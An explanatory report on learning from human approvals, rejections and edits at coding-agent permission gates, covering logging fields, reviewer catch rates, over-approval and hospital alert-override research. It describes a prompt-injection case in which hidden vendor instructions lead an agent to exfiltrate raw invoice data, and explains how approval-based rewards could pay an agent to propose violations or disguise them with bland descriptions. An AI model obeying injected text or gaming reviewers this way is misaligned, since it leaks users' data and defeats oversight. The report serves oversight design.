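# Learning from human approvals, rejections and edits to improve AI agents

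## What a log of approvals, rejections and edits contains

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, change files or send messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking some of these actions. That person, often the user, is the reviewer, and the approval gate is the point at which a proposed action waits for the reviewer's decision. A decision log records what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what happened later. Developers can use the log to learn when the agent can stop asking for permission, how far to trust its confidence, and how to train it.

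Gates are common in coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs most commands or changes files. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that limits what it can access and, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*, also has an approval policy that controls when it must stop and ask. In most of the 15 systems that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers, the reviewer decides on one command or call at a time. A few products ask about a whole plan instead. Approving a plan covers actions that nobody has written out yet, so approvals from two products may not mean the same thing.

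### One request, from proposal to result

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a JavaScript project. The agent reads some files, rewrites a function and wants to run the project's tests. It proposes a tool call, which names a tool (Bash, the command line) and gives its arguments (`npm test`). Ordinary software around the model then checks the call against stored rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks rules that forbid a call, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it, and applies the first match. Commands that only read, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without approval. `npm test` is not one of them, so the software asks the user to approve it unless they have already allowed it.

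The prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command, a notice that the command requires approval, and the options. The agent wrote the description as one of the arguments of the call. After the reviewer approves the command, the software runs it and returns the output to the model, which picks its next step. The most important result may come days later, when the fix is still in the codebase or a colleague has reverted it.

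Four terms help explain how developers use such a record. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts using data. A classifier is a model that sorts an input into one of a few categories, often with a probability for each, such as 0.97 for "allow" and 0.03 for "block". A training signal is any information that determines how the numbers should change, such as a correct answer to imitate. A reward is a training signal in the form of a single number that training tries to raise. For example, a developer can turn the decision log into a reward by counting every approval as +1 and every rejection as −1.

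### The possible answers

Approving a call once permits only that call. Choosing to approve and stop asking also creates an allow-rule, a stored instruction that lets later matching calls run without a question. In the example, the rule would be `npm test *`, which covers the command with any further arguments. Claude Code applies the rule to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, so one keypress can permit hundreds of later calls.

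An accurate count of human approvals depends on how the log labels those later actions. In interactive sessions, Anthropic labels the original choice `user_permanent` and every later action that matches it `config`. The `config` code also covers approvals that come from company policy, permission modes and tools that Claude Code regards as inherently safe, and the event does not show which of these applied. In sessions that run through Anthropic's developer kit, later matches are also labeled `user_permanent`, so counting every event with that label would wrongly include them as new human approvals. The code for a one-time approval, `user_temporary`, is also ambiguous because it includes permission to edit files for the rest of the session.

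A rejection blocks the call, and the reviewer can add a reason for the agent to read. In Claude Code, a bare No in the main conversation ends the agent's turn, while a No with a comment lets the agent continue and use the comment. Reviewers can also attach a complaint to an approval, as in "Yes, but run only the unit tests next time", but the decision event that Claude Code exports has no field for that comment. The Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for connecting coding agents to editors, also provides for a rejection that the software remembers, the counterpart of an allow-rule.

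An edit changes the action and lets the changed version run. Anthropic's example for developers is cleaning up a file path before execution. Claude Code logs this as an acceptance, so an analyst can find the edit only by comparing the arguments at the time of the decision with the arguments that ran. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a fuller record with the original, the exact changes, the final version, the reviewer's rationale and a flag called `intent_preserved`. The flag shows whether the reviewer improved how the decision was expressed or replaced it with a different decision. Users also make edits by accepting a file change and rewriting it an hour later. These edits happen outside the approval gate, so only a comparison with later versions of the file will reveal them.

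An interrupt stops or redirects the agent in the middle of its work, often when no approval request is pending. A log that covers only approval requests misses these interrupts, and it misses more of them as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Interrupts are not always objections. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

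Finally, a request may get no answer. The user may dismiss the prompt, close the laptop or never see the request, which in some set-ups can wait indefinitely. The Agent Client Protocol requires an agent to treat pending requests as not approved when the work is cancelled. That is the right default for execution but a poor one for learning, because the user hasn't judged the action. Claude Code counts a dismissed prompt as a rejection but gives it its own code, `user_abort`, so an analyst can exclude these cases. Shahid and colleagues also want to distinguish silence from a reviewer deliberately declining to decide.

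### Approved, acceptable and useful

An approval in the log shows only that the reviewer said yes. The action may still be unacceptable, meaning that the user would not endorse it if fully informed about it. Even an acceptable action may not serve the user's goal. For example, an agent trying to fix a bug may run a test suite with permission and without harm, but the tests may never run the faulty code.

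*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an action can be approved and still be unacceptable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file may even serve the user's goal in a narrow sense, because the auditor can add up the rows, but it violates the instruction to send only totals.

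Hossain and colleagues tested how often reviewers approve requests that violate the user's instructions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them violations, and varied what the prompt showed. Participants approved 55.0% of the violations when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43.3% when it gave the exact arguments, and 32.5% when it gave the user's original instructions and a full history of events. A fourth design combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence. Participants then approved 24.2%, although the uncertainty around this last drop is wide enough to include no effect. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Violations are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so these rates may not carry over. What the prompt shows probably still affects approval there, which means the same action can be recorded as approved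 in one log and rejected in another.

### Three uses, and the one most open to gaming

The log can help developers decide when an agent should ask for approval. They can derive rules from it or train a permission model, which decides whether a proposed action is allowed, blocked or sent to a person. The log can also help estimate confidence. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to a group of actions, about 90% of them should succeed, and developers can check this against past records. Finally, developers can train the agent on the logged decisions to change its behaviour.

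Training the agent carries the most risk of gaming, because it changes what the agent proposes. A poor permission model lets bad actions run, and a poor confidence estimate misleads people, but neither changes the proposals. Training shifts the agent towards whatever reviewers approve, including actions whose flaws they miss.

The figures from Hossain and colleagues give a sense of the size of the problem. Take a reward of +1 for an approval, −1 for a rejection and 0 for proposing nothing. Under the short prompt, a violation earns on average

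0.55 × (+1) + 0.45 × (−1) = +0.10,

which is better than doing nothing. Under the fourth design the same sum comes to about −0.52. Harmless requests earn more than violations in both cases (+0.83 and +0.72), so the reward does favour good behaviour where the agent has a good option. Where it has none, the short prompt still pays it to try. It would also pay for a blander description or a duller file name, if either raised the approval rate. Raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is known as reward hacking.

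The uses can overlap. A permission model that only filters actions becomes a reward once someone trains the agent to pass the filter.

### What one record needs

The table sets out a record for the `npm test` request, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Action and exact arguments | Bash, `npm test` | A paraphrase, above all the agent's own, can hide what ran |
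| Context shown | Description, command, options; no history | The answer depends on what the reviewer could see |
| Time taken to decide | 1.8 seconds | A yes faster than anyone could read is weak evidence |
| Position in the session | 23rd request, 50 minutes in | Attention may fade over a session |
| Why the request appeared, and with what probability | No rule matched; probability 1 | Without this, nobody can tell which actions the log leaves out |
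| Decision | Approve once | The seven answers mean different things |
| Reason | None given | The same No can concern safety, taste or timing |
| Edited version | None | The correction shows what the reviewer wanted instead |
| Later outcome | One test failed; fix still in place after 30 days | The result can contradict the approval |
| Model version | Exact name and version | A newer model proposes different actions |
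| Consent | Permission rules yes, training no | Allowing a command is not agreeing to become training data |

Decision times need careful interpretation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists them as evidence that human approval is more than a formality, along with edit rates, rejection rates, the information displayed and checks on sampled reviews. But a long delay may only mean that the reviewer took a break, and times are comparable only between similar prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full history.

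The probability field, which records how likely a case was to be sent to a reviewer, is easy to leave out and impossible to reconstruct afterwards. A log has human decisions only for the cases that some rule or person chose to show a reviewer, a condition statisticians call selective labels. Suppose a product normally lets read-only commands run without review but sends a random 5% of them to a reviewer. Each record in this audit sample stands for 1/0.05 = 20 commands, so an analyst can weight it accordingly, but no weighting can correct for commands that had zero probability of being reviewed.

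An analyst can use the log to identify mistaken approvals, but almost never mistaken rejections, because a rejected call produces no result. Claude Code logs whether a command succeeded. With detailed logging on, it also records the identifier of any commit the command made, so an analyst can later check whether the commit was reverted.

Privacy and consent limit what most of the other fields can record. By default, Claude Code omits the text of prompts and the arguments of commands from its exported log, so the details most useful for learning are missing. Shahid and colleagues advise keeping sensitive content in separate encrypted storage and putting only references or cryptographic fingerprints in permanent logs. If the log records consent separately for each use, a user can allow their data to be used to reduce approval prompts but refuse to have private code in a training set. The developer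 can also identify which records to remove when a user withdraws consent.

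## What an approval shows, and what a high approval rate hides

Users of coding agents approve almost everything the agents ask to do. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of the requests Claude Code showed them. By August, this approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports a rate of 97.1% for one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

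These percentages cover only the actions that people were asked about. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, so most calls ran without anyone deciding on them, and users rejected roughly one in 220 of all calls.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that many users approve permission requests by reflex. That may be right, but attentive users could also produce this gap, because plans give them more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to reject a request to run `npm test`.

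### One rate, two explanations

A high approval rate can come from a good agent or from an inattentive reviewer. Let *a* be the share of requests that are acceptable. Let *t* be the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of unacceptable ones that the reviewer approves. Then

approval rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Suppose 97% of an agent's requests are acceptable and its reviewer never makes a mistake. The approval rate is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 97%. Suppose 80% of another agent's requests are acceptable, and its reviewer approves 98% of those and 93% of the rest. The approval rate is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.93, which is also 97%. A false allow is an unacceptable action that runs because a person or a permission model let it through. The first reviewer produces no false allows, while the second produces 186 per 1,000 requests.

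More approvals don't help, because the log gives only one number and the equation has three unknowns. The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Claude Code may have improved, or its users may have become less careful. The mix of people answering prompts probably changed too, since some had moved to auto mode, where a permission model answers for them.

The agent's proposal can also influence the reviewer's judgment. In a randomized trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. They chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favor 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agent's skill at choosing cannot explain the agreement. Many of the analysts would presumably have agreed with a different option if the agent had favored it. An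 approval therefore doesn't show that the reviewer preferred the proposal to the alternatives.

### A test with one dangerous command

Developers can measure *f* directly by showing reviewers requests known to be bad. Anthropic did this in the study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

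The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way) and approved it in the other 910. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The permission model behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The design's main weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. People probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work or leak their employer's passwords. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones should be harder to catch. The catch rate in everyday work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

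The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so part of the drop may reflect who got that far rather than growing fatigue. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

Anthropic's data are less direct, but they come from real sessions rather than an artificial setting. A model re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. A person or a stored rule had let those actions through. The share in ordinary sessions is presumably much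 lower, because this sample includes only flagged sessions.

### What people miss in a game

The 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command, and the published result is a single average. A public browser game gives more detail about which threats people miss. Players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure, and lose points for approving threats or blocking safe commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game.

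| Type of threat | Example | Threats approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a malicious scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package whose name imitates a real one | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

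Players were best at spotting commands that look destructive. They missed credential theft about three times as often, perhaps because a command that only reads a file seems harmless.

The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. Like `npm test`, it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, so the command doesn't show what it will do. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history displayed the script just above the prompt, but most players still approved the command. Players missed three such `npm run` threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same type. The kind of history that helped reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues may help only if people read it, which is less likely under a time limit.

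Players also blocked many safe commands. They stopped 45% of requests to run `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build files and looks much like the command that deletes everything. They stopped 43% of requests to free a network port by ending the process using it, and 59% of requests to download packages from an internal server. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. At the other extreme, 7% approved every prompt.

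Some commands had no right answer. Players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a settings file for the command line. Some developers keep passwords in that file, so whether the command leaks anything depends on the machine.

The game's miss rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Players were under artificial time pressure, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, so they had good reason to look closely. That probably helps explain why they caught about two-thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers, who had no warning of attacks, caught fewer than one in seven. Comparing miss rates between types of threat is more useful, since players faced all of them under the same conditions.

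### What one approval is worth

With a few assumptions, these results show how much a developer learns from one answer. Suppose 1 request in 200 is dangerous. Reviewers approve 86.4% of the dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's study, and 97% of the safe ones, which is close to the overall rate in Claude Code. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are dangerous and 9,950 are safe. Reviewers approve about 43.2 of the dangerous ones and 9,651.5 of the safe ones. The chance that an approved request is dangerous is therefore

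43.2 / (43.2 + 9,651.5) ≈ 0.45%.

Before the reviewer answered, it was 0.50%. The approval has hardly changed the estimate.

A rejection is more informative. Reviewers reject 6.8 dangerous requests and 298.5 safe ones, so the chance of danger after a rejection is

6.8 / (6.8 + 298.5) ≈ 2.2%.

That is more than four times the starting figure, but a developer who labeled every rejected request as dangerous would still be wrong about 98 times out of 100.

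The 1-in-200 figure is an assumption, and the two approval rates come from different groups of people. The table keeps the starting risk at 0.50% and varies the reviewer. Two rows use the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and count violations of the user's instructions as the dangerous requests. The last row is hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Danger after approval | Danger after rejection |
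|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, average | 86.4% | 97% | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 95% | 97% | 0.49% | 0.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.30% | 2.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.14% | 2.6% |
| Hypothetical careful reviewer | 10% | 97% | 0.05% | 13% |

After 50 prompts, an approval and a rejection mean almost the same thing. A better prompt makes approvals more informative, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues it did not make rejections more informative, because people also rejected harmless requests more often.

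Thousands of approvals in a log may not make up for the weakness of each one, because reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. An approval from an average tester multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89, while one from the hypothetical careful reviewer multiplies them by about 0.10. If mistakes were independent, it would take about 20 average approvals of the same action to match one careful approval. But 20 people who approve `npm run analyze` without looking at the script would all miss the same problems in it, so a developer who counts their approvals as 20 separate checks will be far too confident that the command is safe.

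### How approval changes with experience

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval about twice as often and also interrupt the agent about twice as often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default they never liked.

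Some evidence suggests that the trust is deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But interrupting the agent works only if the user notices the problem in time, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

Code review provides a longer record of how individual people change. Agents often submit finished work as a pull request, a set of code changes that a person reviews before it is added to the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are low partly because reviewers often just leave a comment,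 without approving the changes or asking for new ones.

Over the same seven months, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than earned trust, since people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

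The argument is suggestive but incomplete. The number of comments depends on both the flaws in the code and the reviewer's effort to find them, so an equally careful reviewer would leave fewer comments on better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure code quality directly.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something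 without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that careful or well-informed developers are more careful with approvals.

### Decisions that never reach the log

Many users deal with frequent approval requests by turning them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that permits every command starting with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal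 Codex users had the same rule.

Other users skip the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions in the one-week sample started with every tool trusted. Agents in a sandbox also need to ask for permission less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

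Each of these changes can move the approval rate even if the agent is no worse and the user no stricter. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 requests and rejects 30. If a sandbox makes 840 of the approved requests unnecessary, 130 approvals and 30 rejections remain, and the rate falls from 97% to 81%. An approval rate therefore means little without the share of actions that needed a decision, and comparisons between months or products can mislead if their rules differ.

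Users who trust the agent most are the most likely to switch off approval prompts, so the remaining decisions come disproportionately from newer or more cautious users. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to say they approved requests without close review. Where agents have the most freedom, the log may therefore contain few decisions, and those decisions may be the least careful.

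### Making an approval more informative

Telling people to pay more attention is unlikely to fix this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users keep getting instructions, in guidelines and interfaces, to audit and double-check an agent's work but have almost no means of doing so. Developers can instead change what they ask people to review and what they record about each response.

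Decision time is useful only if it is measured from when the request appears on the reviewer's screen. Yu and colleagues measured the time from the opening of a pull request to its review, and the median grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as comments became rarer. The pull requests probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. Once developers measure decision time from when the request appears, they can plant a few harmless test requests with known answers, as Anthropic did, to see how the catch rate varies with speed.

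The size of the unit under review also matters. Separate prompts for reading, editing and testing might give a reviewer ten trivial decisions, none of which shows whether the work as a whole makes sense. A reviewer can judge that from a plan or a finished set of changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line records of code changes) less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is only a correlation. Units can also be too large. In the same survey, 55% found large changes or changes across many files difficult to review. A sensible compromise might be one decision per plan and a separate one for each step that would be hard to reverse.

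Finally, developers should report approval rates by type of action. Suppose an agent makes 950 routine requests, of which users approve 99%, and 50 requests to delete data, of which they approve 60%. The overall rate is still 97%, which hides the disagreement over deletions. Users also review some types of action more closely than others. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often approve access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. An approval to read a password file may therefore deserve more weight than an approval of a web request, and a developer who pools the two would overrate the web approval.

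## Why people reject, and how to record the reason

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and asks to run `git push`, which uploads its changes to the team's shared copy of the code. The user answers No. A developer who scores every rejection as −1 will train the agent to push less often, but that is the right lesson for only some of the user's possible reasons.

| Why the user said No | Example | What to update |
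|---|---|---|
| The action is harmful | The changes include a password | The permission model and the agent |
| The method is wrong | The push would overwrite a colleague's work, and merging the two versions would not | The agent |
| The timing is wrong | The team has frozen the code until Friday's release | Nothing lasting; the agent can ask again on Friday |
| The agent lacked context | This team uploads to a different server | The project's stored instructions |
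| The user had a change of mind | The user no longer wants the fix | Nothing |
| The user wants to do the step | The user prefers to upload changes by hand | That user's own settings |

A harmful action justifies updating both the permission model and the agent. The permission model can block the next such action right away, while retraining the agent takes longer and may not work every time.

A wrong method and missing context are easy to confuse. One test is whether a careful person with the same files and conversation would have made the same proposal. If so, the agent had no way to know better, and someone should add the missing fact to the instructions the agent reads at the start of each session. A single rejection over timing calls for no lasting change, but if people reject proposals before every release, the instructions should probably mention the release freeze.

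### What people object to in coding sessions

The 500,000 Claude Code interruptions that Anthropic had Claude sort by cause give a rough idea of how common some of these reasons are.

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
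| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

Anthropic doesn't list the causes of the other 32%. In the last three rows, which total 19%, the user had no evident complaint about the agent's work. None of the listed causes is a dangerous action, although some of the unlisted ones may be.

Claude produced these categories by reading each interruption with the session around it, stating a reason and grouping similar reasons. Anthropic's staff then merged some groups and edited their names. For privacy reasons they could not read the sessions, so the shares depend on Claude's guesses about what users were thinking. The largest category also combines missing context with corrections. A developer would want to separate those, since missing context calls for better instructions and corrections call for a better agent.

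*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of coding-agent sessions in which researchers can examine individual objections. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 open-source projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The developers chose to publish logs of their work with the agents, mostly Claude Code. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

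Baumann and colleagues identify three kinds of objection that users type after the agent finishes a turn. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses or reverses the work without offering an alternative ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says the work is broken ("it's still crashing"). In Claude Code sessions, users objected in one of these ways after 45.7% of turns and interrupted another 4.5%.

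That is far more disagreement than appears at the approval gate, where Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Both figures can be right, because they describe different people and one turn can contain many tool calls. Together, they suggest that users express most of their objections in conversation, after the agent has acted.

The classes describe what the user typed, which does not always show the cause. Under the labelling instructions, "on second thought, skip the tests" is a correction, so an agent's mistake and a user's change of mind can receive the same label. Baumann and colleagues also labelled whole sessions by the user's general behaviour. Users kept changing their goals in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and in 8.0% of the others.

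Users often interrupt just after the agent finishes planning. The tool call that submits a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code and means that many objections are to the direction of the work rather than to a particular command.

The 45.7% figure is uncertain because a small, cheap model assigned the labels. On 100 prompts that two people had labelled, the model chose the right class 67% of the time and correctly separated pushback from other prompts 79% of the time. If it wrongly labels 21% of all prompts as pushback or not pushback, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% (if every error is a false alarm) or as high as 67% (if every error is a miss). The two kinds of error probably cancel out to some extent. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the labels at face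 value.

### What hospitals learned by asking for reasons

Hospitals have long asked clinicians to explain why they override software warnings. When a clinician orders a drug, software checks the order and may warn, for example, that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The clinician can override the warning, often after choosing a reason from a list. The roles are reversed at an approval gate, where a person checks the software's proposed action. But in both cases a busy person has a few seconds to explain why they disagree with the software.

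Patients' records can be used to check clinicians' reasons for overriding warnings. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. They judged 338 of these overrides appropriate, and a pharmacist then looked for evidence that the clinicians' stated reasons were true. The pharmacist found evidence of monitoring in only 35.5% of cases where clinicians had said they would monitor the patient, and of dose changes in 60% of cases where they had said they would adjust the dose. There was evidence that the patient had already tolerated the combination in 80.8% of cases where clinicians gave that reason.

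Promises were less reliable than statements about the past. Some clinicians may have meant to order a test and forgotten. The sample also came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so others may keep their promises more often. "I'll do it myself" at an approval gate is a similar promise, and a developer can check it by seeing whether the user did the step.

Clinicians chose "Other" 98 times in this sample and left the explanation blank 80 of those times. The pharmacist still found a likely reason in the notes for 70 of the 80. This is encouraging for agents, because session logs also contain a lot of context from which a person or a model might infer a reason.

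The accuracy of a reason can also depend on what the person is objecting to. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examines 93 intensive-care overrides in which clinicians called the warning inaccurate. Two reviewers, who agreed in 94% of cases, judged the override appropriate for 40 of 48 allergy warnings, 21 of 30 dose warnings and none of 15 drug-interaction warnings. The standard for interactions was strict, since any real risk to the patient made the override inappropriate, however rare the harm. The clinicians may have used "inaccurate" to mean "true, but we are watching this patient closely". An average accuracy of 66% would not show this difference between warning types, so developers should check the reasons for each type of action separately.

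### Long lists, short lists and angry comments

The reasons people can choose from affect their answers. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared ten US sites, where clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million interaction warnings in 2016. The sites offered between 3 and 100 reasons each, and 177 in total, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. Three categories covered 78% of the overrides that came with a reason: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

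Seven sites offered reasons for overriding a drug interaction warning that made no sense, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", usually because they used one list for every kind of warning. Clinicians chose these reasons in about 4% of the overrides with a reason, so some of them were choosing carelessly. Wright and colleagues suspect that people faced with a long list pick the top item or a random one.

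A short list doesn't guarantee that people will give a reason, though. Two of the sites offered three reasons and made giving one optional. Clinicians gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one site and 82% at the other, so something else about the software or the workplace must have caused the difference.

Some preset reasons are so vague that they add no information. In the two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only confirms that someone overrode the alert. Clinicians typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

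An option to postpone can distinguish bad timing from disagreement. A blood-pressure alert described in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* included the choice "Remind me next visit", and clinicians used it 14.6% of the time. Without that choice, many of them would presumably have overridden the alert, and the log would have wrongly recorded disagreement.

Free text can be very useful when people do write it. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) read samples of the comments on 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group, each of which had at least ten comments. They found that 62 of the rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement. One alert was meant to warn of low potassium in patients taking a heart drug, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Another recommended blood tests for patients on an immune-suppressing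 drug, including patients who used it only as eye drops.

The tone of the comments helped identify faulty rules, but the number of comments did not. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by the share of comments that contained signs of frustration, such as particular words and punctuation. Of the top 20 rules, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection. A trained classifier found 17. The hospital group decided the classifier wasn't worth the effort and now sends its staff all the comments every day, with the angry ones highlighted.

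It is less clear that acting on the reasons leads people to object less. After the potassium rule was fixed, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. The correction for eye drops did not significantly change the number of alerts. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes a randomized trial of a flu-vaccine alert, which the team reworded because nurses wrongly believed that they needed a doctor's signature to order the vaccine. The new wording had a negligible effect on how often the alert fired. These studies measured the number of alerts, not the share that clinicians overrode, so they don't show whether clinicians found the revised alerts more convincing. The potassium case does show that a complaint can reveal a faulty rule, and that fixing the rule can remove many needless interruptions.

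### A procedure for recording reasons

The hospital evidence favours an approval gate with a short list of reasons suited to the action, a free-text box, and regular checks on the answers.

1. Block the action as soon as the reviewer says No, and only then ask why. Offer the six reasons in the table at the start of this section, plus "Something else", and let the reviewer skip the question with one key.
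2. Provide an optional text field and store the reviewer's exact words alongside the chosen reason.
3. Have a model guess the reason from the session and highlight it, so that the reviewer can confirm it with one key or choose another. Hide the guess in a random tenth of cases.
4. Every month, have two people independently assign reasons to the same 100 rejections, without seeing what the reviewer or the model chose.
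5. Compare the stated reasons with later events. If the user said "not now", did the user approve the same action later?

Reviewers who approve commands by reflex will probably confirm suggested reasons by reflex too. Hiding some of the suggestions shows how much they influence the answers. If reviewers choose "wrong method" in 40% of cases when the model suggests it and in 15% of similar cases when they see no suggestion, the suggestions are producing many of those answers.

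The two coders show whether the categories are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two people who label almost everything "wrong method" will agree often without thinking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

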